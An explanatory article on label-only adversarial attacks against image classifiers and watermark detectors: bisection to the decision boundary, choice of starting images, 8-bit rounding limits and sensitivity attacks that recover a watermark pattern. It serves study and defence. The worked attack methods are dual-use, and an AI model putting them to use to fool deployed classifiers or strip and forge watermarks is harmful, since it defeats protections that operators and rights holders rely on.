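# Label-only attacks on image classifiers: finding the decision boundary by queries

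## The attacker who sees only labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". In a label-only attack, someone sends pictures to the classifier and uses only the labels it returns to find a barely altered picture that gets the wrong label. Papers also call these attacks "decision-based" or "hard-label". They belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of how learning systems fail when someone tries to make them fail. Researchers first worked out the idea in 1997 and 1998, before today's classifiers existed, to attack watermark detectors, which report only whether a picture carries a hidden mark.

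### Images, regions and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. This list is a vector, or a point in a space of 30,000 dimensions. Two pictures that differ only by faint noise are close together in this space.

The classifier gives a label to every point in this space, though most points would look like static to a person. This divides the space into one region per label, and a region may consist of several separate pieces. The decision boundary is the set of images at which the label changes, meaning that any neighbourhood of such an image, however small, contains images with different labels. The boundary between two labels is flat in a linear classifier, but in a neural network it is a curved surface that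 no short formula describes.

An adversarial example is an image close to an original image but on the other side of the boundary. The difference between the two images is the perturbation. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) describe how VGG-19, a well-known object-recognition network, can correctly identify a tiger cat but return "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. People often cannot see the change.

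The literature mostly uses two measures of how close the altered image is to the original. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. To see how they differ, suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier returns "light" when $3x_1 + x_2 \geq 400$ and "dark" otherwise. The original image is (80, 60), which gives 300 and so "dark". To reach "light", the attacker must raise the sum by 100. The smallest L2 perturbation adds 30 to the first value and 10 to the second, for a length of 31.6. It changes the first value more because the classifier is more sensitive to it. The smallest L∞ perturbation adds 25 to both values, which reduces the largest single change from 30 to 25 but increases the length to 35.4.

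Neither L∞ nor L2 distance measures what a person would notice. Raising all 30,000 values of a small picture by 2 gives an L∞ distance of 2 and an L2 distance of about 346, but few people would see the change. Changing one value by 200 gives a smaller L2 distance, 200, but leaves a coloured dot.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than the original one. A targeted attack must produce the particular wrong label the attacker chose, which is harder because the nearest part of the decision boundary may lead to a class other than the target.

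### What the attacker may have

An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel value rises. One backward pass through the network yields all 30,000 of these rates, and the attacker shifts each pixel value in the direction that increases the error. Brendel and colleagues call these attacks gradient-based.

Many systems return scores along with the label, say 0.83 for "tiger cat" and 0.09 for "lynx". An attacker who sees these scores can estimate the gradient without having the model. They can raise one value in the image slightly, send the altered image, and see how much the score changes, for example from 0.8300 to 0.8297 for "tiger cat". Doing this for every value takes about 30,000 queries, where a query is one image sent and the answer that comes back. Published score-based attacks use fewer.

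With labels alone, the same procedure fails for an image well inside its region. The label stays "tiger cat" whichever value the attacker nudges, so every estimated slope is zero. The attacker can use labels to measure the classifier's sensitivity only at the decision boundary, where a small change can flip them, so label-only attacks operate there.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to compute adversarial examples, and sends them to the real classifier, which they often fool too. Brendel and colleagues cite work in which examples built on several substitutes at once succeeded up to 100% of the time in certain settings. To train a substitute, the attacker usually needs the target's training data or something like it.

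Transfer and label-only attacks are hard to separate when the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers. Nicolas Papernot and co-workers did this in 2017 with artificial images. Brendel and colleagues describe the target in that experiment as supplying labels, whereas the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the queries as score-based. The method doesn't require scores, because labels are enough to train a substitute. Brendel and colleagues still treat it as a variant of transfer, and use "decision-based" only for direct attacks, in which the attacker works on the target's own boundary without building a second model. They also questioned whether the approach would scale to varied photographs, which nobody had yet shown. It had worked on handwritten digits, where the members of a class look much alike.

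Model extraction uses the same queries to obtain the model itself or a working copy. The attacker has to learn how the model behaves over the whole range of inputs, whereas a label-only attack needs to know the boundary only near one original image. NIST accordingly classifies extraction as a breach of privacy and adversarial examples as a breach of integrity, in which the system produces outputs that it should not.

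### Two taxonomies and an ambiguous word

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks almost entirely by the information they use. NIST sorts them along several dimensions. In its scheme, a label-only attack takes place after training, targets integrity, requires query access and control over the test images, and assumes "black-box" knowledge, meaning little or no knowledge of how the model works. The term "black-box" does not specify whether the attacker sees only labels or also confidence scores, because NIST's definition of query access covers both. The 2025 edition makes this distinction only at the next level down, where it divides black-box evasion ("evasion" is NIST's term for attacks with adversarial examples) into score-based and decision-based attacks.

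| What the attacker has | Brendel and colleagues | NIST, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its gradients | Gradient-based | White-box evasion |
| Scores for each query | Score-based | Black-box evasion, score-based |
| The final label for each query | Decision-based | Black-box evasion, decision-based |
| A substitute model | Transfer-based | Transferability, under its own heading |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), NIST's draft of a newer edition, is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It keeps the main dimensions of the 2025 scheme: learning method, stage of attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. However, its emphasis has changed. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers, and mentions a new index for them in the 9 November bulletin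 announcing the draft. The 2025 edition is the reference for the division of evasion attacks on classifiers.

In the broad sense, an "oracle" is any system that answers queries without showing how it reached the answer, which includes both a classifier that returns scores and a detector that answers only yes or no. Brendel and colleagues report that "oracle attack" often referred to score-based attacks, and they avoided the term because it does not convey what information the attacker gets. Writers on watermarking used "oracle" for the yes/no detector, which is much closer to the label-only case. NIST's earlier draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, also lists "oracle" as a keyword.

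### The problem stated formally

Write $x_0$ for the original image, $N$ for the number of pixel values in it, and $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns for an image $x$. The untargeted problem is

$$\min_{x \in [0,255]^N} \; \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) \neq C(x_0).$$

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $C(x) = t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. For an L∞ attack, the L∞ norm replaces the L2 norm. Brendel and colleagues minimise the squared L2 distance, which has the same solution as minimising the distance itself.

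The attacker can compute the distance between two images without a query, since it has both. But it must query the classifier to learn whether the label for an image meets the condition. Each query tests one image and returns a yes or no, so it yields at most one bit, and a yes does not show how far the image is past the boundary.

Even so, the form of the problem gives something away: the best image always lies on the decision boundary. Suppose it did not, and lay strictly inside a region with an acceptable label. The attacker could then move it a little towards $x_0$, the label would stay acceptable, and the distance would shrink, so it was not the best image after all. The search therefore comes down to finding the point of the boundary nearest to the original. (If the boundary itself carries the old label, the attacker has to stop just beyond it, and in practice every attack works to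 some tolerance.)

The attack also needs a starting image with an acceptable label, and Brendel and colleagues assume that the attacker knows at least one, however different it looks from the original. Such an image is easy to get. For an untargeted attack, they draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255 and discard any draw that receives the original label. For a targeted attack, any picture that the classifier puts in the target class will do. To make a tiger cat pass for a Dalmatian, they began with a correctly labelled photograph of a Dalmatian. The classifier is wrong only once the attack has made the picture look like the cat while keeping the label "Dalmatian".

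The condition can be almost any yes-or-no test. Brendel and colleagues' examples include requiring the correct label to drop out of the classifier's top few guesses and, for speech recognition, a criterion based on the word error rate. The formula omits the query budget, the number of queries the attacker may make. With unlimited queries, the attacker could in principle map the boundary as finely as desired, so the practical question is how small a perturbation the attacker can find within a given budget.

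### Why hiding the scores does not remove the problem

An operator might stop returning scores to hinder attackers. This defeats any attack that estimates slopes from scores, but it doesn't change the classifier's decision regions. Every adversarial example still exists, at the same distance from the original image, and the labels still show which side of the boundary any image falls on. A transfer attack that relies on the attacker's own data is unaffected.

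An attack that uses only labels can be far less efficient than one that uses gradients. Brendel and colleagues counted the passes that different attacks made through ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, and averaged the counts over 20 images. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes per image. Their own label-only method, the Boundary Attack, needed 1.2 million forward passes per image, each of them a query, to find perturbations of comparable size. They add that far fewer are enough if the attacker only wants a change that people cannot see.

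Their most instructive test concerned defensive distillation, a defence that suppresses useful scores from the inside. A classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the "temperature" $T$ is normally 1. In defensive distillation the operator trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs the second at $T = 1$. Take $T = 100$ and two classes. To output a probability of 0.993 during training, the network needs a gap of about 500 between its raw scores. At $T = 1$ that same gap makes the probability of the losing class about $e^{-500}$, which a computer working in ordinary single precision rounds to zero. The probabilities have become a label in all but name, and their gradient vanishes.

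In early tests, distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Then Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner applied such attacks to the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and success returned to almost 100%. Brendel and colleagues gave their attack only the top label. On handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), the median squared L2 distance per pixel value rose from 0.0036 for the ordinary network to 0.0042 for the distilled one. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.0000056 to 0.000013. They call these results fairly similar, which is generous for CIFAR-10, where the typical perturbation became about one and a half times as long. But their attack still worked on both distilled networks, while the fast gradient sign method, a simple gradient-based attack, failed on both. They also expected label-only attacks to cope better than others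 with randomness in the model and with robust training, but the defence they tested was distillation.

They then tried two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one for recognising over 500 brands and the other for over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with the names it identified, but the researchers gave their attack only the name. For some pictures, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the attack found perturbations as small as those on the research networks, around $10^{-7}$ on the same squared scale. Most were between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, which makes their unsquared lengths roughly 100 to 300 times as large, and some left slightly visible noise. The commercial models were therefore harder to fool, though for most samples the original and altered pictures were still close to indistinguishable. The test shows that the attack can succeed on a deployed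 system without using scores. It gives little evidence of how often the attack succeeds, because the researchers selected the pictures themselves, displayed only five per model, and gave no success rate.

Attackers outside research may seldom need such elaborate methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without running any optimisation.

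## Finding the boundary on a line between two images

Somewhere between the original image and the starting image the label has to change, and the attacker can find the place by mixing the two. Write $x_0$ for the original, as before, and $s$ for the starting image. The blend is

$$x(a) = (1-a)\,x_0 + a\,s, \qquad 0 \leq a \leq 1,$$

with the same $a$ for every pixel value. At $a = 0.3$, each value has moved 30% of the way from the original to the starting image. A blended value always lies between two legal values, so every blend is a picture that the attacker can send. Most papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and the distances below are on that scale unless they are in pixel levels.

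The line must contain a boundary point. Say that a blend "passes" if its label is acceptable to the attacker and "fails" otherwise. The original fails and the starting image passes. Let $a^*$ be the largest number for which every blend with $a < a^*$ fails. Then there are passing blends at $a^*$ or arbitrarily close above it, and failing blends at $a^*$ or arbitrarily close below it. Every neighbourhood of $x(a^*)$ therefore contains both kinds, so $x(a^*)$ is on the boundary. The argument works for any classifier, including one that is not smooth or not a neural network.

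Bisection finds such a point quickly. The attacker starts with the interval from 0 to 1, whose lower end fails and whose upper end passes, and queries the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new upper end if it passes and the new lower end if it fails. The lower end still fails and the upper end still passes, so the new interval contains a crossing and is half as long. The attacker then repeats the step on this interval. After $k$ queries the interval has length $2^{-k}$, and the images at its ends are $2^{-k}\lVert s - x_0 \rVert_2$ apart.

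In this example, two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values each, are an L2 distance of 60 apart. The label changes once along the line between them, at $a = 0.63$, which the attacker does not know.

| Query | Blend tested | Answer | Interval left | L2 distance between its ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | fails | 0.5 to 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | passes | 0.5 to 0.75 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.625 | fails | 0.625 to 0.75 | 7.5 |
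| 4 | 0.6875 | passes | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.6299 | fails | 0.6299 to 0.6309 | 0.06 |

Seventeen queries bring the last figure down to about 0.0005. An attacker who tried the blends in order from $a = 0$ might need over 1,000 queries to match ten steps of bisection, and about 131,000 to match seventeen. No other method can guarantee more from labels alone, because $k$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ cases. The number of pixels affects the query count only through the distance between the two images. The same count holds outside image recognition. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on classifiers of tabular data and gives the number of steps as proportional to $\log(1/\tau)$ for a tolerance $\tau$.

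The attacker keeps the upper end of the interval because its label is acceptable. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) does this and stops an L2 search once the interval is shorter than $N^{-3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. For 150,528 values that is about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$, which takes 26 queries. The attack needs this precision because it next tries tiny random changes around the boundary point, and the point's distance from the boundary must be much smaller than those changes. The search also assumes that the classifier answers reliably. One wrong answer can make the attacker discard the half of the interval that contains the crossing, which is why some defences add noise to the answers.

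### Several crossings and third classes

Bisection is guaranteed to find a crossing, but it may not be the one nearest the original. Suppose the blends pass between 0.2 and 0.35 and from 0.7 onward, and fail everywhere else. The first query, at 0.5, fails, so the attacker searches the upper half and ends up at 0.7. In the example above, that point is at a distance of 42 from the original, while the crossing the attacker missed, at 0.2, is only 12 away.

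Multiple crossings seem to be uncommon between ordinary photographs. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) plots a network's output along lines between pairs of images. For most pairs in its data set, the line crosses the boundary once, far from both images. The plots with several crossings are hand-picked exceptions. Such crossings were more frequent among test images than among training images, which is a slight problem for the attacker, whose pictures will usually be new to the classifier.

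A coarse scan gives some protection. Nine queries, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, will detect any passing stretch longer than a tenth of the line, and the attacker can then bisect below the first blend that passes. For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues make a starting image by mixing uniform random noise into the original and gradually raising the noise's share until the label changes. This has much the same effect because it approaches the boundary from the original's side.

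A third class on the line causes trouble only if the attacker isn't careful about which labels count as passing. Suppose the blends of a tiger cat and a Dalmatian are labeled "tiger cat" up to a Dalmatian weight of 0.4, "lynx" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "Dalmatian" after that. In an untargeted attack "lynx" passes, so bisection converges on 0.4, even though the starting image was a Dalmatian. In a targeted attack "lynx" fails just as "tiger cat" does, so bisection converges on 0.6. Chen and colleagues' definitions convert every answer to $+1$ for a pass or $-1$ for a fail before the search uses it. An attacker who looked for any change of label could end a targeted search at 0.4, where the labels on either side are "tiger cat" and "lynx".

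### Why the crossing is seldom the nearest boundary point

The line was chosen for convenience and need not cross the boundary at the point nearest the original. For example, the two-pixel classifier from the previous section returns "light" when $3x_1 + x_2 \geq 400$, the original is (80, 60), and the nearest boundary point is 31.6 pixel levels away. If the starting image is (120, 220), the line reaches the boundary at $a = 100/280 \approx 0.357$, at the point (94.3, 117.1), which is 58.9 levels from the original. Bisection along this line can locate that point to any precision, but it cannot find a closer one.

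If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $h$ from the original, a line from the original that makes an angle $\theta$ with the normal (the direction perpendicular to the boundary) meets the boundary at distance $h/\cos\theta$. In the example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.54. In a space of many dimensions it is usually far smaller, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. With 150,528 values, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 1/388. A flat boundary 0.1 away would then be about 39 away along a typical random line that reaches it. Half of all random lines lead away from the boundary and never meet it.

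This agrees with what researchers see in trained networks. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers from the existence of adversarial examples that most natural images lie near the boundary, even though random noise rarely changes their labels. It also cites earlier measurements in which the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the boundary is far from the image in most random two-dimensional slices through the image space.

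Two published figures give a rough idea of the gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, found that the boundary of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs lay at an average L2 distance of 49.4 in the direction of Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues attacked a 50-layer ResNet, also on ImageNet, and reached a median untargeted distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries. The ratio of nearly 60 is only indicative, because the images were different and one figure is an average while the other is a median. If anything it is too low, since the attack may not have found the nearest point. A flat boundary 0.84 away would lie at about 326 along a typical random line, far beyond the measured 49.4 and further than the range of pixel values usually allows. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore a fair approximation near the original image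 but not across the whole line.

Bisection gives the attack a starting point. Later steps either move this point along the boundary or search for a direction in which the line crosses the boundary at a shorter distance.

### The floor set by 8-bit pixels

Blends have fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole levels from 0 to 255. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255, or 0.0039, apart in L2 distance. The 0.0005 guaranteed after seventeen queries is smaller than that, so the guarantee can hold only for a system that accepts fractional values.

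Rounding shifts each value by up to half a level, with a root-mean-square shift of about 0.29 of a level. Over 150,528 values this adds up to an L2 distance of 0.44, over seven times the interval left after ten queries. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the direction of the boundary, nearly all of this shift runs parallel to the boundary and is harmless. Only about 0.29 of a level, or 0.0011, runs across it. On a line that meets the boundary at a right angle, bisection reaches this scale after 16 queries. A slanting line needs fewer, because a shift of 0.0011 across the boundary moves the crossing much further along the line. If the crossing is 50 times as far away as the nearest boundary point, it moves by close to 0.06, a scale that bisection reaches after ten queries. On this estimate, the last ten or more of the 26 halvings in HopSkipJumpAttack would not locate the boundary any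 more precisely on a system that takes only 8-bit files.

If an attacker searches in fractional pixel values and rounds only at the end, the saved image may revert to the original label. Rounding every blend before sending it to the classifier prevents this. The classifier still labels the two ends differently, so bisection still works, and the attacker keeps the last rounded image that succeeded.

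Rounding also limits how small the final perturbation can be. If the original is an 8-bit image and the attack changes every value by less than half a level, rounding restores the original. Chen and colleagues convert an L2 distance to levels by dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ and multiplying by 255. Their median distance of 0.84 comes to about 0.55 of a level per value, so some of the smallest perturbations in the literature are almost too small to store in an ordinary image file.

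### Other paths to the boundary

The argument that a boundary point exists doesn't depend on the path being straight. It holds for any gradual change from an image that fails to one that passes, and some of these changes don't require a second photograph.

One way to reach the boundary is to lower the original's contrast by blending it with a uniform grey picture. This works for an untargeted attack as long as the classifier gives plain grey a different label from the original. It is little use for a targeted attack, because the attacker cannot choose which label grey gets. The method suits attacks on watermark detectors, because a plain grey picture contains no watermark. But the path can be long. If the original's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the grey picture of the same average brightness is 97 away.

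Another method is to grey out the pixels one at a time in a fixed order. For a 224 by 224 picture, this gives a path of 50,176 steps, and at some step the label changes between two images that differ in only one pixel. Bisection over the number of greyed pixels finds such a pair in 16 queries. Up to seven more queries, varying only that pixel, narrow the difference to at most one level in each colour. Every image on the path is a valid 8-bit image, so rounding is not a problem. However, the result has a large, plainly visible grey area, and its distance from the original depends on where the greying began.

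A third option is to start by brightening the image, as the RayS and ADBA attacks do by raising every pixel value by the same amount. Liu and colleagues, who use both attacks for comparison, measured average L2 distances to the boundary of 148 and 115 for these two starts, against about 50 for random noise. Networks seem to tolerate a uniform change in brightness much better than noise.

For L∞ attacks the straight line is a poor choice, because it shrinks all differences in proportion and the largest one alone determines the distance. Chen and colleagues clip instead. They choose a limit $c$ and pull back every value of the starting image that differs from the original by more than $c$:

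$$x_i(c) = \min\{\max\{s_i,\; x_{0,i} - c\},\; x_{0,i} + c\}.$$

The clipped image is the starting image when $c$ equals the largest difference and the original when $c = 0$, so the attacker can bisect on $c$. In the two-pixel example, the differences are 40 and 160. The straight line crosses the boundary with a largest change of 57 levels, while clipping crosses it at $c = 25$, the smallest possible L∞ distance in this example. Clipping works this well because both values happen to move toward the boundary. In a real starting image, many of the 150,528 values move away from it, and clipping cannot change their direction.

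*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents TEA, an attack that also leaves the straight line, but does so to preserve edges. TEA moves a photograph of the target class towards the original but changes it less at edges, where the photograph's brightness changes sharply. The early layers of image networks respond to edges, so keeping them should preserve the target label for longer. Once this stops working, TEA changes one small patch at a time, with smaller changes towards the patch's border so that it creates no new edges.

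Across four networks, TEA needed 251 queries on average to cut the distance to the original by 60%, against 845 for the next-fastest attack. This advantage is limited to the early stage. On ResNet-50, Swaminathan and Akgün switched from TEA to another attack after about 600 queries on average. The median distance with this combination was 41.1 at 1,000 queries, against 52.1 for the best competing attack, but by 5,000 queries the two were nearly equal, at 18.3 and 18.4.

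### Choosing the starting image

Many later papers follow Brendel and colleagues and start from noise or from any picture of the target class. Chen and colleagues pick the target-class picture at random, and they suspect that such an arbitrary start can trap the attack in a bad local minimum. This is a boundary point that no small move improves, even though other boundary points are much closer to the original image.

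The simplest improvement is to try several pictures and keep the one with the nearest crossing. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues tested this for targeted attacks in *CGBA*. One random picture gave a perturbation of about 85 after about 20 queries. Trying 50 pictures reduced the perturbation by more than 30 and took only about 110 more queries. Their attacks then also converged faster.

Fifty full bisections would take about 1,000 queries, but one query is enough to reject most lines. The attacker tests each new line at the best distance found so far, and if that image is not adversarial, the crossing on the new line is probably further out. With 50 pictures in random order, the best distance improves three or four times after the first picture. The search therefore takes 49 single tests and three or four bisections, or about 110 to 120 queries in all, which would explain the reported number of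 queries.

Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, argue that a good starting image should be close to the original and differ from it in only a few pixels, so that the attack has fewer values to search over. They cut out the part of a target-class photograph that matters most for its label, such as an animal's face, and paste it into the original at a random size and position. They find this part with a substitute model, though they expect other ways of cutting out the object to work too. They make 50 composites and send them to the classifier in order of distance from the original until one gets the target label, which typically happens within the first ten.

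In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, an attack counted as successful once the L2 distance fell below 25.89. Attacks that started from the closest available photograph of the target class needed a median of 5,485 queries to succeed. Starting from pasted patches reduced the median to 1,541, and tuning the settings to the patches reduced it to 1,028. The share of attacks that had succeeded after 500 queries rose from 4% to 29% with patches, and to 32% with tuning. Closeness explains only part of this improvement, since the attack also confined its search to the region of the patch, and a full-sized photograph has no such region.

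The success criterion also makes the method look better than it is. The distance limit of 25.89 corresponds to a change of 0.05 in every value of a 299 by 299 picture, but an obvious patch can stay under the limit, and some of the composites met it before the attack had refined them. Diehl and colleagues acknowledge that a picture visibly containing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial.

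For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues replace plain noise with noise that resembles the original image. They divide the image into small blocks, measure how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block, draw random noise with the same profile, and keep only the sign of the change to each value. This takes no queries. They compared this noise with the usual starting points by the distance to the boundary on ResNet-50 and by the share of 200 images on which an attack on a vision transformer, ViT, succeeded within 500 queries. They ran the ViT attack with two search methods, the one from ADBA and their own.

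| Starting direction | Average L2 distance to the boundary | Success with ADBA's search | Success with Liu and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Uniform noise | 49.7 | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| Random image of another class | 55.2 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Noise matched to the original | 28.9 | 75.5% | 85.5% |

Starting from the matched noise instead of a random image nearly halves the distance to the boundary, but with ADBA's search it succeeds no more often. It succeeds more often only with the search proposed alongside it, which processes the image in pieces that follow the noise pattern. On a network trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks, ADBA's search succeeded 45.0% of the time from uniform brightening and 28.5% from the matched noise. The distance to the first crossing is therefore a weak guide to whether an attack will succeed, and the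 value of a starting image depends heavily on the search that follows.

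## Measuring the classifier's sensitivity one pixel at a time

Bisection brings the attacker to a boundary point, but a single point gives no hint of where a nearer one lies. For that the attacker needs the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Write $b$ for the boundary point and $w$ for the normal there. Where the boundary is smooth, a small enough piece of it is nearly flat, so for an image $y$ close to $b$, the sign of

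$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(y_i - b_i)$$

determines which side of the boundary $y$ is on, and so which label it gets. The component $w_i$ is the classifier's local sensitivity to pixel value $i$. Its sign gives the direction in which to change that value, and its size gives how far a change there counts compared with the same change elsewhere.

The overall scale of $w$ is arbitrary. A detector that compares $2p_1 - p_2$ with 1 gives the same answers as one that compares $4p_1 - 2p_2$ with 2, so an attacker can learn only the ratios between the weights from labels, which is enough to fix the direction of $w$.

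Suppose a detector for four-pixel images answers yes when $2p_1 - p_2 + 0.5p_3 + 0 \cdot p_4 \geq 1$. The attacker doesn't know this formula but has a test image, (0.5375, 0.375, 0.4, 0.5), that scores 0.9, just short of a yes. The attacker changes one pixel at a time, searches by bisection for the smallest change that turns the answer into a yes, and restores the pixel before changing the next.

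| Pixel | Hidden weight | Change that flips the answer | Reciprocal of the change | Reciprocal divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 2 | +0.05 | 20 | 2 |
| $p_2$ | −1 | −0.10 | −10 | −1 |
| $p_3$ | 0.5 | +0.20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| $p_4$ | 0 | none | taken as 0 | 0 |

The smallest change $\delta_i$ to pixel $i$ that flips the answer is the one for which $w_i\delta_i$ makes up the missing 0.1, so $w_i = 0.1/\delta_i$. The attacker doesn't know the 0.1, but it is the same for every pixel, so the reciprocals $1/\delta_i$ give the weights up to scale.

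The weight of $p_4$ may not be exactly zero. That pixel can move by at most 0.5 in either direction, so any weight smaller than 0.2 would also have produced no flip. Raising $p_1$ to 0.5825 brings the score to 0.99, and then only weights below 0.02 go undetected. However, rounding distorts the estimates more when the image is closer to the boundary. If changes have to be whole levels out of 255, the flips from the first test image come after 13, 26 and 51 levels, which gives weights in the ratio 2 : −1 : 0.51. From the closer image they come after 2, 3 and 6 levels, and the ratio is 1.5 : −1 : 0.5.

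Suppose the original image is (0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5), which scores 1.5, and the attacker wants the classifier to output no. The straight line from the original to the test image crosses the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.26. If the attacker instead moves from the original in the direction opposite to the recovered weights, they cross the boundary at 0.218, the shortest possible distance.

### The attack on watermark detectors

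Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described this procedure, now called the sensitivity attack, in *Public Watermarks and Resistance to Tampering* (1997) and again in a longer article in 1998. A watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to mark a picture. The simplest schemes use a correlation detector, which multiplies each pixel value by the matching value of the pattern, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The detector's weights are the secret watermark itself, so an attacker who measures the sensitivities recovers it.

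The attacker needs a detector to query. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, give two examples: a website that checks whether pictures are authentic and a media player that enforces copyright. They add that someone who has estimated the pattern can both remove it and embed it in other pictures to produce forgeries.

In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) describes his attack. He damaged a marked picture until the detector could barely find the watermark. Then he raised and lowered each value in turn by a fixed amount and noted which changes made the watermark disappear. Finally, he applied all the successful changes together to the undamaged picture, scaled down until they were just enough to remove the watermark. With a fixed step, each value takes at most two queries, but the answers show only the sign of the sensitivity and roughly whether it is large.

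### Why about N tests and not 2^N

Suppose the pattern is +1 or −1 at each of $N$ pixels. Cox and Linnartz pointed out that an attacker never has to guess the whole pattern. Close to the boundary, changing a single pixel can change the output, so the attacker can find each sign separately. This takes on the order of $N$ tests, whereas there are $2^N$ possible patterns. For a 512 by 512 greyscale picture, $N$ is 262,144 and $2^N$ has nearly 79,000 digits.

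An attacker can't do much better than that. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) estimate that each test reveals at most one bit. $N$ independent signs contain $N$ bits, so an attacker needs at least $N$ tests to be sure of all of them.

The argument has several premises, and they hold up unevenly. The most important is that the effects of separate changes add up, which means the boundary has to be flat over the range that the tests cover. For a correlation detector this is exact. For a curved boundary, suppose that changing pixel $i$ by $\delta$ changes the underlying score by $w_i\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i\delta^2$, where $h_i$ measures the curvature. If the test image is $\varepsilon$ short of the threshold, the flip comes at the $\delta_i$ that makes this expression equal to $\varepsilon$, and the attacker's estimate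 is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_i} = w_i + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i\,\delta_i.$$

The error grows with the size of the change, so it is largest for the pixels with the smallest weights, which need the largest changes to flip the label. Starting nearer the boundary reduces this error until rounding becomes the main source of error.

A second assumption is that changing one pixel can change the classifier's answer. This is less reliable for large images, because each pixel contributes only a tiny share of the total, and the attacker has to keep the test image very close to the boundary for one pixel to matter. Westfeld tested 4,096 values of one image, and 2,802 of them had no effect in either direction.

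Finding the sign of a value's weight takes one or two queries, but measuring the weight itself takes a bisection. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, bisecting each to the nearest of 256 levels takes eight queries per value, or about 1.2 million in all. That is as many as Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack used for an entire attack on ResNet-50, and the resulting map covers only one boundary point.

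On a flat boundary, measuring at a single point is enough, because the normal is the same everywhere and the attacker can apply it immediately to the original image. On a curved boundary, the map becomes inaccurate as the attacker moves, and each new map takes another $N$ measurements. The attack also relies on the detector answering as many queries as the attacker likes and always giving the same answer to the same picture. Operators can break the first condition by limiting queries and the second by randomising the detector.

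### Fewer measurements, and noisier ones

In *New sensitivity analysis attack*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2005) reduced the number of operations to at most $n+1$ for a signal with $n$ values, without iteration. This figure is plausible because a flat boundary in $n$ dimensions has $n$ unknown weights once the scale is fixed, and each boundary point gives one linear equation for them. In the four-pixel example, one search to get near the boundary and one more for each pixel would be enough. If the weights are arbitrary numbers, an operation can't be a single yes-or-no answer, because $n+1$ such answers can distinguish only $2^{n+1}$ watermarks.

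Their later model makes the cost explicit. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin let the attacker make $L$ measurements of $K$ queries each, for $KL$ queries in total. If the bisection starts from an interval of width $A$, the variance of a measurement is

$$\sigma_N^2 = \sigma_{\text{floor}}^2 + 4^{-K}A^2,$$

where the first term stands for errors such as rounding that no amount of bisection removes. Once the second term has dropped below the first, further halvings are wasted. It then pays to measure again from a different, randomly chosen starting interval, so that the errors are independent and averaging reduces them.

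They also found that, for the same large number of measurements, changing one value at a time never gives a larger error than changing all of them at once, because the other unknown weights don't interfere. This applies to an attacker who knows the detector's form and threshold and wants an accurate estimate of every weight. An attacker who needs only a rough overall direction can get it from far fewer random probes.

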